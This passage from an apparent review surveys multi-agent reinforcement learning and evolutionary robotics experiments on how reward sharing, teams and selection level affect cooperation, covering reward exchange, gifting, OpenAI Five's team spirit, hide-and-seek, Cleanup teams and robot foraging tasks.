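In Commons Harvest, total reward nearly doubled when s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, where all five runs recovered. The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33. Agents cooperated fully once they valued each partner's apple at somewhere between a third and two-fifths of their own. Under a fully shared reward, each agent would keep only a seventh of its own reward (s = 0.14).

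The change was more gradual in Clean Up, where Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.25 and 0.29. That estimate depends on their significance cut-off of 0.1. They rejected s = 0.29 because its total was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and both games would have had the same level.

Before reward exchange, three agents in one recorded Clean Up run cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After reward exchange, one of them cleaned full time. It ate no apples and received all its reward from its share of the others' apples.

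The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, and reward exchange did not raise the agents' total reward. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 divided among the other four. Red gives the eater the most immediate reward, but eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones therefore leads its partners to eat more of them later, and it gets a share each time. This makes green mushrooms worthwhile even for a selfish agent. Agents that started alone and gained partners gradually learned this, while those that started in a full group of five ate almost only red ones. An experimenter who had trained only full groups might have mistaken this failure to learn for an effect of selfish incentives.

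In the main procedure, agents with a lower s have also trained for longer, which could explain some of the improvement. A second experiment partly addresses this. Willis and colleagues took agents that had only played alone and trained them in full groups of seven with a fixed s. Agents that kept all their reward did not learn to cooperate. Agents at the self-interest level did, and they earned more than agents with a fully shared reward in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Willis and colleagues suggest that giving agents a larger stake in their own results makes credit assignment easier and lazy agents less likely. Agents that kept slightly more than the self-interest level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. A group that has already become selfish may therefore need more sharing than one that has not.

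Full cooperation here means doing as well as the best trained group, which can be far below the best possible result. In Commons Harvest, seven cooperating agents collected fewer apples than one agent playing alone. With a fully shared reward, all seven would have earned more if one had harvested alone while the other six stood in an empty corner. Reward exchange removed the conflict of interest, but the agents still faced a hard coordination problem.

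### Rewards that agents give each other

Agents can also decide for themselves when to give reward to others, which is called gifting. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions, in which the giver either loses as much as it gives or draws on a fixed allowance for the episode. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) lets each agent i choose, at every step, what fraction wᵢⱼ of its reward rᵢ goes to each partner j. Agent i then learns from the sum of wⱼᵢrⱼ over all agents j, including itself. The reward exchange of Willis and colleagues is the special case in which the fractions are fixed and equal for all partners.

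Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied gifts at the giver's expense. If player i gives gᵢ, its reward changes by

−gᵢ + (the sum of the others' gifts)/(N − 1)

Wang and colleagues proved that nobody gives anything at equilibrium in a single round, because a gift always leaves the giver worse off. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Wang and colleagues trained agents in stag hunts 1,024 times per setting, with and without gifts of 10. When the penalty for hunting alone was 10, allowing gifts raised the share of runs that ended in joint hunting from 0 to 19 percent. The share rose from 8.6 to 21.4 percent when the penalty was 6, but fell from 25.4 to 22 percent when it was 2. With four players, it rose only from 5.1 to 7.4 percent.

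The proposed explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky. But in a single round, a gift cannot make hunting the better choice, because both players choose at the same time and each receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages. The improvement must come from how gifts change the course of learning. It is modest, since about four in five pairs still failed to hunt together.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of fixed-size incentives. In an earlier method, MATE, agents exchange tokens worth a set amount. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a token must be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but the token must be worth at least 10. In another method, LIO, each agent learns what incentives to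 offer, but it needs time to adapt when the payoffs change.

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, computes the incentive from the rewards themselves. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent then learns from

own reward − (lowest difference it sent) + (lowest difference it received)

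If one player keeps defecting on a cooperator, the defector reports 4 and the cooperator replies with 0 − 4 = −4. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it earns 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 1 against a defector. This remains true if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

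Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a version of Harvest with twelve agents. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well in the larger games. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, cooperation under MATE deteriorated in all but one case. This barely affected DRIVE, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. Agents with envy and guilt terms did badly throughout, but the comparison used the weights Hughes and colleagues chose for their grid games. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a guilt weight of 0.05 reduces the defector's reward of 4 by only 0.2, so defecting still brings a higher reward than cooperating.

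DRIVE depends on honest reports. An agent that sends false differences can impose penalties on partners that did nothing wrong. If no agent takes part, the original dilemma remains.

### Who pays for incentives

Punishing free-riders benefits the whole group but reduces the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to someone else. This is called a second-order social dilemma. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analysed it in a ten-player public goods game. Punishers contribute to the public good and also lose 0.35 for each defector they punish. With four defectors in the group, an agent that contributes but doesn't punish ends up 1.4 ahead of a punisher.

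Learning therefore replaces punishers with contributors who don't punish, and once the punishers are gone, defectors can exploit the contributors freely. In Dong and colleagues' calculations, no starting mixture led to lasting cooperation. They also noted that groups in earlier experiments with learned incentives alternated between cooperation and defection.

Cooperation could last if punishers also punished contributors who failed to punish. Dong and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no extra punishment, based on homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. Contributors and punishers behave alike towards the public good, so the remedy gives members of the less common group some chance of switching to the more common one. When punishers are common enough, this pressure to switch outweighs the advantage of not punishing. They built a similar pressure into learning agents and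 obtained stable cooperation in a public goods game and a commons game.

The envious agents in Harvest also kept punishing. Each fine reduced the punisher's reward by 1, although Dong and colleagues say that punishers in that experiment lost nothing. An envious agent still punishes because its reward formula subtracts more than 1 for a rival's lead. A selfish agent would have no such reason, so the designer solved the second-order dilemma in Harvest by building envy into the reward formula.

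### Cooperation by design

If a designer rewards agents for their partners' success, it may seem misleading to say that cooperation emerged. Wang and colleagues object that prosocial weights require someone with the power to make the agents care about one another. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that fully shared reward assumes away the question of how an individual comes to be altruistic.

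Experiments that build social preferences into agents' rewards cannot explain why self-interested agents would come to care about others. In one of Hughes and colleagues' tests, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents with a guilt term often did, solely because of that term, although pressing the button could only lose them apples. Agents with prosocial weights, envy, guilt or a preferred angle could not change these settings. In a social dilemma, an agent that wanted only apples for itself would have good reason to set them to zero if it could. However, researchers have also used evolution to search for social preferences.

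The objection is weaker for behaviour, because agents with a motive to help often failed to cooperate. Five prosocial agents could not coordinate their efforts when the payoff depended on the lowest effort among them, and seven agents with a fully shared reward harvested less than one agent alone. When agents did cooperate, the designer had not specified who would clean the river or when they would set off. The designer also could not know in advance how much sharing a game would need. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a fixed share of their profits to discourage overfishing. Everyone would know the incentive was designed, but the nations would still have to find out how large a share was enough.

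## Experiments with several teams in one environment

A prosocial weight usually applies equally to all of an agent's partners. Where several teams act in one environment, the designer can instead share reward only within each team. In some games the teams are opponents, and one gains only what the other loses. In others the teams use a common resource, such as a river or orchard, and all of them could do well.

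### OpenAI Five and team spirit

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game over ten months by playing against itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public.

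Wins alone give a learner little guidance, so the researchers also rewarded smaller successes. Some rewards, such as 5 points for winning, went to all five heroes. Others, such as those for collecting gold, went only to the hero responsible. A parameter called team spirit, τ, set how far the heroes shared this second kind. Each hero learned from

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × the team's average reward

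The average includes the hero's own reward, so a hero keeps more than 1 − τ of what it earns. At τ = 0.5, it keeps 60 percent of its own reward and receives 10 percent of each teammate's, so it values a teammate's point at a sixth of its own.

The researchers wanted to end at τ = 1 because a team wins or loses together. They started with a lower τ because sharing rewards adds noise from teammates to the gradient. If the five heroes' rewards were independent, a hero would need five times as much data at τ = 1 as at τ = 0, but only 11 percent more at τ = 0.5.

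In short test runs, τ = 0 was best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later on, though they compared the values only in early training. In the main run, they had raised τ to 1 within about five months. The tests therefore support starting with a low τ, but they don't show how much raising it later helped the system beat the champions. The researchers also tried drawing τ at random for each game and giving the heroes its value as an input, hoping to produce both selfless and selfish styles of play. They soon dropped this because it did not seem to help.

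At one stage all five heroes moved together along a single path and fought anyone they met, leaving the resources on the rest of the map uncollected. To prevent this, the researchers assigned heroes to areas and penalised them for leaving, but in a later comparison this made little difference.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents divided up the work in a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game. After that, every hider received a reward of 1 on each step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each hider had a reason to shelter the whole team because it received the same penalty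 whether a seeker saw it or a teammate.

The hiders and seekers received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the map. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulated physics made possible. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. The agents learned these strategies without the evolved internal rewards that researchers had used to train teams for Capture the Flag.

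When building a shelter, hiders often fetched separate boxes. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes before the search began than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Each member of a three-hider team locked fewer than half as many boxes as a lone hider, perhaps because the number of boxes was limited. This comparison varies team size but not the reward, so it does not show whether hiders with individual rewards would also have shared the work. The division of labour probably did not depend on parameter sharing, since agents with separate networks went through the same six stages, although they needed more games.

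### Teams around one river

Teams can also help agents that are not direct opponents. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Cleanup as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or six individuals. Teammates each received their team's average reward. The individuals earned little. Agents earned more in two or three teams than in one team of six, even though the single team was the only arrangement with no conflict of interest.

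Incentives alone would suggest the reverse, because splitting a group into more teams makes contributing less worthwhile. If the agents in a public goods game form T equal teams and the fund multiplies contributions by k, a contribution of 1 brings the contributor's team k/T, so it benefits the team only if k is greater than T. But the single team in Cleanup cleaned enough. In its most common outcome, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, whereas with two or three teams, two agents cleaned and four picked.

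Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then let each agent divide its concern among itself, its team and everyone. With three teams of two, each agent learned from

self weight × own reward + team weight × team average + system weight × average of all six

All six agents used the same three weights, which add up to 1. The researchers tried all 21 combinations possible in steps of 0.2. The table gives the average reward per agent for four of them. Its middle columns show how much an agent values another agent's apple compared with its own.

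| Self, team and system weights | Teammate's apple | Outsider's apple | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents earned at least 30 percent more under each of the best five mixtures than under full sharing. Purely selfish agents earned the least. Four of the five mixtures gave most weight to the team, including one with a team weight of 1. The other was 0.2 self and 0.8 system, which means an agent values each partner's apple 0.4 times as much as its own. That is close to the weight at which Willis and colleagues' agents began to cooperate fully in their seven-player version of the game.

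Under full sharing, all six agents would have gained if two of the four cleaners had switched to picking, but they failed to learn this. Radke and colleagues explain that each cleaner already received a share of every apple, so it had little to draw it towards picking. An apple that an agent picks adds a sixth of a point to its fully shared reward, but a third of a point to a reward weighted 0.2 self and 0.8 system. The fully shared reward is also noisier than this mixture.

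Some self-interest also makes picking more attractive than cleaning. That corrected the balance in a group with too many cleaners, but too much self-interest can leave too few. With a weight of 0.4 on individual reward and 0.6 on team reward, the group had fewer than two full-time cleaners, and the pickers ran short of apples.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, looked for the best team size by training a single team at a time. In Cleanup, the average reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall in larger teams. They describe two opposing effects of adding teammates. An agent is more often rewarded while cleaning, because a teammate is eating at that moment, and this helps it learn to clean. But credit assignment also becomes harder. In a team of four, the two cleaners worked on different halves of the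 river, while in a team of six, two of the three cleaners covered the same stretch.

Part of the fall in Cleanup may be due to crowding, because larger teams shared the same orchard. The comparisons with six agents in every arrangement avoid this problem. In a much simpler game with four locations, the researchers allowed for team size by comparing each team's result with the best it could have achieved. A lone agent earned 25 percent of its maximum and a pair earned 67 percent, but larger teams did little better than pairs.

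### Agents that choose how much to share

Testing 21 mixtures is practical only if all the agents use the same one. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) proposed that each agent learn its own reward weights, and *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) tested the idea at greater length. Each agent has one policy for playing Cleanup and a second that can adjust the agent's reward weights every 96 episodes. The second policy learns from the average reward the agent received after sharing.

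An agent with a system weight of 0.8 puts 80 percent of its reward into a common pot, and its share of the pot is proportional to its weight. If six agents share everything, and two of them pick 700 apples each while the other four clean, each agent receives 233. If one picker lowers its system weight to 0.8, its reward rises to 314. If a cleaner lowers its weight to 0.8 instead, its reward falls to 193, because it has no apples to keep and gets a smaller share of the pot. Pickers therefore have a reason to share less and cleaners do not, and a cleaner can earn more by becoming a picker.

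Agents that started with full sharing and could change their weights earned 34.2 percent more than agents with full sharing throughout. They earned slightly less than agents that always shared fully within teams of two, but divided the rewards more equally. Tilbury and Radke then gave a new population the learned weights, which differed between agents, and kept those weights fixed. This population earned the most they had seen in Cleanup, slightly more than the teams of two, and also divided the rewards more equally. At least part of the benefit therefore came from the weights themselves rather than from changing them during training. A longer paper, *Adaptive Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (2025), reports that the method also beat fixed full sharing in a second environment.

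Agents that set their own weights could stop sharing, and pickers stood to gain by doing so. If every picker kept all its apples, no agent would have a reason to clean. Sharing did not collapse in this way over 340 million training steps, though pickers still had an incentive to stop sharing.

### Conduct towards outsiders

Agents on a team can cooperate to beat another team. OpenAI Five subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so anything that helped one team hurt the other. The table shows how a hero's reward changes when it gains 1 point, when a teammate gains 1, and when an opponent loses 1.

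| Team spirit | Hero gains 1 | Teammate gains 1 | Opponent loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With a team spirit of 0, a hero gains from giving up 1 point only if its opponents lose more than 5 in total, but with a team spirit of 1, they need to lose only more than 1. Raising team spirit therefore makes heroes more willing to sacrifice points, both to help teammates and to hurt opponents. Researchers who study human conflict call this combination parochial altruism. It also resembles the between-group term of the Price equation, which depends on a group's success relative to other groups rather than its absolute success.

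Neither OpenAI Five nor hide-and-seek shows how such agents would treat an outsider they had no reason to fight, because everyone outside the team was an opponent. Baker and colleagues later tested their hide-and-seek agents on other tasks, but these covered skills such as navigation and construction. Agents may also spare their teammates only because the rules leave them no choice. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (2024) describes a game environment that blocks attacks on teammates, since such attacks could slow learning.

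In Cleanup, how agents treat other teams has to be inferred from who cleans the river and who eats apples. With three teams of two, two of the teams usually provided one cleaner each, while both members of the third picked apples. Sharing rewards had resolved the dilemma within two teams, but the third team was free-riding on them. The cleaners' work does not show that they were trying to help the third team, because cleaning the river for their own teammates also benefited everyone else.

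Radke, Larson and Brecht directly measured how agents treated members of other teams in both of their 2022 papers, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. Agents could see which team a partner belonged to, but not which agent it was or what it had done before. In the first of these experiments, 30 agents played in teams of various sizes. When they were split into five teams of six, they quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected against members of other teams when b was 2, but cooperated with them when b was 5.

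The second result is surprising, because cooperating with an outsider reduces the team's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back. Radke and colleagues calculated that cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2/(b + 1), or one in three when b is 5. In these games the chance was one in five. They also assumed that agents choose without knowing their partner's team. An agent that can see it has met an outsider does better for its team by defecting, however large b is.

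Radke and colleagues suggest that games with teammates favour cooperation so strongly that agents also learn to cooperate with outsiders. Noise may also have contributed. In a team of six, cooperating with an outsider lowers an agent's reward by a sixth of a point, while the result of a single teammate's game can change it by up to one point when b is 5 and up to half a point when b is 2. If the noise kept agents from learning about the smaller loss, their cooperation with outsiders was a learning error, like that of Mintz and Fu's agents, and better credit assignment could remove it.

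The later experiment, with 25 agents in five teams, varied the cost of cooperating and how often teammates met. Agents rewarded only for their team's results had an incentive to defect in eight of the nine settings, but they learned to cooperate in five. Cooperation became less common as the cost rose from 1 to 3 with the benefit b fixed at 5.

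## Evolutionary experiments that select individuals or teams

In the experiments with several teams, designers changed how much reward the agents shared. An evolutionary experiment can instead keep the scoring fixed and change only how the algorithm uses the scores to choose parents. Waibel and colleagues did this with their teams of ten simulated robots in three tasks. Cooperation was unnecessary in one task, necessary in another, and put the cooperating robot at a disadvantage in the third.

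### Three foraging tasks

The robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, scored by pushing tokens to a strip along the white wall of a square arena half a metre wide. One robot could push a small token, but moving a large one took at least two robots. Each robot's neural network had three hidden neurons and 32 connection weights, and its genome was the list of those weights.

The solo task had six small tokens, each worth 1 point to the robot that delivered it. The joint task had four large tokens, each worth 1 point to every robot on the team, including those that had not helped. The costly task had six small and four large tokens, scored the same way. In that task, a large token brings the team 10 points and a small one brings it 1. But Floreano and Keller point out in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010) that a robot gets 1 point for delivering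 either kind, and the large token is harder to deliver. In Hamilton's rule, the extra difficulty is the cost and the 9 points for teammates are the benefit.

Each population had 100 teams. The algorithm tested every team ten times for three minutes, chose parents with probability proportional to their scores, and recombined and mutated their genomes to produce the next generation. Waibel and colleagues ran each of the twelve combinations of task, team composition and level of selection 20 times for 300 generations. They then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times, so the results describe the best teams that evolved rather than typical ones.

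| Task | Clonal teams, either level of selection | Mixed teams, individual selection | Mixed teams, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | In between | Best, close to the maximum | Worst |
| Joint | Best | Lower | Lower, about the same |
| Costly | Best, with a larger share of the large tokens | Lower, with a larger share of the small tokens | Lower, with a larger share of the large tokens |

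### Why the level made no difference to clones

For clonal teams, the result in the table follows from how the algorithm chose parents. The chance of selection was proportional to the score, so a team's chance equalled the sum of its members' chances. Because all ten members carried the same genome, that genome had the same total chance whether the algorithm selected individuals or teams, even if one clone outscored the others.

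The level of selection could matter if only the highest scorers became parents, because individual selection might then favour a genome that produces one excellent robot and nine poor ones. Waibel and colleagues tested this by choosing parents only from the best 30 percent and still found no difference in any task.

### Why it mattered to mixed teams

Mixed teams under individual selection did best in the solo task, largely because the algorithm tried more genomes rather than because of selfishness. It tried 1,000 genomes per generation with mixed teams, where every robot had a different genome, but only 100 with clonal teams. In a control experiment, Waibel and colleagues reduced the mixed population to 100 robots and tested each clonal team only once. Both set-ups then tried 100 genomes, ten times each, and the difference in performance disappeared.

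Team selection still gave the worst results for mixed teams in this control. As with a shared reward, the other nine robots' scores obscured what each robot had contributed. The algorithm also chose a parent at random from each successful team, so a poor robot on a good team was as likely to reproduce as the robot that had contributed most.

In the joint task, every member of a team received the same score, even a robot that stood still while two others pushed, so individual scores provided no more information for selection than team scores. The best clonal teams scored up to 70 percent more than the best mixed teams, and equalising the number of genomes did not remove the gap. Waibel and colleagues then gave 5 points to each of the two robots that delivered a large token, instead of 1 point to all ten team members. With this change, mixed teams did better under individual selection than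 under team selection, but clonal teams remained ahead. Clonal teams may have kept their lead because a clone only has to work with copies of itself, while a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

In the costly task, mixed teams had about the same total score under individual and team selection, but for different reasons. Individual selection was efficient, but it produced robots that concentrated on small tokens, which offered the team only 6 of the 46 points available. Team selection favoured large tokens but was inefficient at finding the robots that delivered them well.

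In another run, changing who received the points changed which tokens the robots collected. Mixed teams evolved under individual selection for 300 generations, with 5 points for each robot that delivered a large token, and came to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Waibel and colleagues then changed the reward for a large token to 1 point for every team member. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a larger share of the small tokens and the team score had fallen. Selection had made the average robot worse off because it favours robots that score higher than their competitors. Cooperation did not collapse completely because the simple networks could not reliably tell the two kinds of token apart.

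Waibel and colleagues say the switch introduced a credit assignment problem, but it also changed the incentives. Before the switch, a large token was worth five times as much to a robot as a small one, and afterwards both were worth the same. The collapse is therefore better evidence that robots evolve to pursue their own points than that unclear credit slows selection.

Team selection also prevented exploitation among unrelated robots in an earlier experiment where robots could signal the position of food. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) found in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* that honest signals evolved readily among genetically similar robots and under selection between colonies. Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved deceptive signals, and their colonies did worse. Signalling put the signaller at a disadvantage because it attracted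 competitors to the food.

### Clones as the safe choice

Waibel and colleagues recommend clonal teams when a designer cannot tell how much cooperation a task needs, and they advise against mixed teams under team selection. In their sample of earlier work, most researchers used clonal teams with team selection. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) explains that with clones, the designer only has to find one good set of weights. Without clones, each robot needs a measure of its own contribution, and calculating this exactly means comparing the results of every possible subset of the team. Ten robots have 1,024 subsets, and each extra robot doubles the number. But a swarm of clones needs a central computer to update all the robots together, so this approach can't be used for robots that must keep learning on their own after deployment.

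Selection on a group's total also ignores how the members divide it. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) simulates groups of agents that graze, burn energy and exchange resources. Its measure of group fitness includes what the members graze minus what they burn. It leaves out exchanges within the group, since one member's gain is another's loss. A group in which one member takes from the rest can therefore score as well on this measure as one that shares evenly. A separate term favours groups whose members live longer.

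### Between clones and strangers

Clonal teams have a relatedness of 1 and mixed teams a relatedness of 0. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* filled in the values between, using groups of eight robots and individual selection throughout. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, six of each clone's seven partners are copies of it, and the outsider has no copies. The average share of copies among a robot's partners is

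(7 × 6/7 + 1 × 0)/8 = 0.75

which is the group's relatedness, apart from a tiny correction for copies elsewhere in the population. Groups with clones in the proportions 6:1:1 and 3:3:2 gave values of about 0.54 and 0.25.

When a robot delivered a food item, one output of its network determined whether it kept or shared the item. Keeping it gave the robot c points, and sharing it divided b points equally among the other seven robots. The experimenters could therefore set the cost and benefit exactly, which biologists can rarely do with animals. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for each combination.

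The robots began by sharing about half their items. After 500 generations, sharing was close to zero where r was below c/b and close to 100 percent where r was above it. Unrelated robots hardly shared even when the others gained 100 times what the sharer lost. When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping items. Average sharing stayed near one half, but the populations drifted apart, and sharing varied among them more than ten times as much as it did when r was above or below c/b.

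The rule held even though a moderate mutation often changed how well a robot foraged by more than 25 percent, and in almost 60 percent of cases the mutation's effect depended on the robot's other genes. But costs and benefits were additive, so the experiment does not test van Veelen's objection about benefits that depend on how many others cooperate. Sharing also took no skill, because the robot had already delivered the item and shared only the points.

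### When cooperation takes skill

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, pairs of robots searched for food, and occasionally one became stuck. It could eventually free itself, but it got free five times faster if its partner stopped foraging and stayed close by. The researchers measured how often this help would occur by chance by making the stuck robot invisible to its partner. Clones helped at about four times the chance rate, and unrelated robots helped at less than a sixth of it.

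Reciprocity might have allowed unrelated robots to cooperate, since partners stayed together throughout a test and could return favours. The researchers therefore gave each robot an input recording how often its partner had helped it when it was stuck. After 2,000 generations, robots in ten populations of unrelated pairs foraged efficiently but still hardly helped each other, regardless of how often their partners had helped them.

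The network was capable of reciprocity. When the researchers rewarded reciprocity directly, they bred robots that helped only helpful partners. These robots did badly when nearly all the others were selfish, but they could spread once they were common enough. When the researchers added about one reciprocal robot per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity lasted in all 15 runs.

Reciprocity was difficult to evolve from selfishness. Among 62 reciprocating genomes that the researchers bred to be as close as possible to a selfish one, the closest still differed from it in 15 of its 182 connection weights. Robots with genomes between the two did badly. Some paid so much attention to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others collided with their partners and could not get away. When few partners reciprocate, selection does not favour mutations that make robots better at reciprocating.

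Starting with robots that always helped did not solve the problem, because selection removed helping before any robot became selective. Pairing robots with clones half the time at first, and later only with strangers, did not solve it either. Self-interested agents did learn tit-for-tat in the partner-choice experiments of Anastassacos and colleagues, but they only had to choose between two actions, whereas the robots had to notice a stuck partner, drive to it, wait and then go back to foraging.

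Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, found a similar obstacle where cooperation involves no sacrifice. Each of their two robots earned 50 points for catching a hare, 500 for catching a stag together and nothing for catching a stag alone. The researchers compared the robots with a standard theoretical model in which a single gene decides whether an individual hunts stags, running each version 30 times. The table gives the number of runs in which stags caught by both hunters made up about half or more of all prey caught.

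| Starting population | One-gene model | Robots with random partners | Robots with clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare hunters | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Random behaviour | 30 | 3 | 12 |

Most clonal populations did not learn to hunt stags together, even though clones have no conflict of interest and a mutation changes both hunters at once. The risk of hunting a stag alone was only part of the problem, since 25 of 30 populations with random partners still hunted mostly alone when a stag caught alone was worth as much as a hare. The robots also had to settle on the same animal and reach it in time, which took several behaviours that a single mutation was unlikely to produce together.

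*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether signalling evolves when it carries useful information. Two simulated e-puck robots share a genome and are selected on their average score, the conditions that earlier work found most favourable to cooperation. Each robot scores for the time it spends on a patch of food, which it can detect only when it is on top of it. It can also send a signal, and its partner can tell where the signal comes from.

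Three runs of 150 generations produced three robot strategies with similar scores. In one run, the robots signalled when they were on the food. In another, they signalled almost constantly when they were off it, which helped them find each other. In the third, they never signalled. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared and they spent 93 percent of their time on the food.

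Three more runs, in a larger arena, led to the same three strategies but very different scores. Robots that signalled on the food spent 55 percent of their time there, silent robots 39 percent, and robots that signalled off the food 23 percent. Team selection therefore preserved a way of signalling that worked worse than silence. Signalling and responding are useful only together, so a pair can remain stuck with a poor strategy even when both robots would gain from a better one. Three runs per condition are too few to show how often this happens.

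### Individual and team fitness together

A designer can use both individual and team fitness. In *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, Rollins and Schrum (2017) evolved three predators that chased two prey on a grid whose opposite edges were joined, so the predators could not corner prey against a wall. Each prey fled from the nearest predator. Chasing it selfishly usually led everyone round in circles, so the predators had to surround it.

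Rollins and Schrum scored the predators in three ways. Individual fitness measured a predator's own catches and its final distance from each prey. Team fitness measured the team's catches and the average distance of all three predators from each prey. The combined version kept all six measures separate and ranked one predator above another if it was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designer therefore did not have to set the weight on the team's success that a prosocial reward requires.

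Each predator in a team came from its own population, so the populations could specialise. Every genome was tested in ten random teams per generation. After 300 generations, in 30 runs per condition, team fitness alone had produced clearly the worst hunters. Adding team measures to individual fitness made little difference.

The distance measure probably explains the poor result. A successful hunt often needs a blocker that waits far from the prey while the others drive it forward. If two chasers finish 3 squares from the prey and the blocker finishes 60 squares away, the average distance is 22. All three predators get this poor score, even though the chasers are close to the prey. Under individual fitness, the blocker's distance does not lower the chasers' scores. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen team score can discourage teamwork, but it is weaker evidence about team selection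 in general.

The difference between the scoring methods disappeared when each network had two sets of outputs and could switch between them. The predators used one set mainly for chasing and the other for surrounding and blocking. Nearly all of these teams caught both prey in almost every test, even when scored on team fitness alone. Rollins and Schrum suggest that the second set allowed a half-developed blocking behaviour to persist until it became useful.

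Individual fitness worked much better here than in the token-pushing task of Waibel and colleagues, largely because hunting involved little sacrifice. A predator that helps surround a prey may well catch it itself, whereas a robot that pushes a large token gives up time it could spend on small ones. The separate populations may also have made coordination easier, since each predator always met partners from the same two populations.

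### Small networks and simple tasks

The token-pushing robots had fewer than 15 neurons and no memory. They could not recognise a partner, return a favour, punish a free-rider or choose whom to work with. Self-interested learning agents have used several of these abilities to sustain cooperation. The selfishness of unrelated robots under individual selection therefore shows what happens when relatedness is the only route to cooperation. More capable agents may have other routes.

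Waibel and colleagues also left out tasks that reward specialisation. They cite evidence that robots that behave differently from one another do better in such tasks, so the advantage of clones may be smaller there. Clones can still divide work if they respond to different situations, but their single genome has to encode every role.

In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) compares these experiments to animal breeding. The experimenter designs the first generation, decides what counts as success and picks the parents, and the arena is far simpler than any natural habitat. Muir's selectively bred hens are therefore a closer counterpart to these experiments than wild animals are.

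The results also may not hold for larger networks. In the stag hunt that began with hare hunters, replacing one gene with a network of eight hidden neurons reduced the number of cooperative populations from all 30 to none. A network with millions of weights that also learns during its lifetime could change the outcome again, making cooperation either more or less common.

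## Experiments that combine learning with evolution

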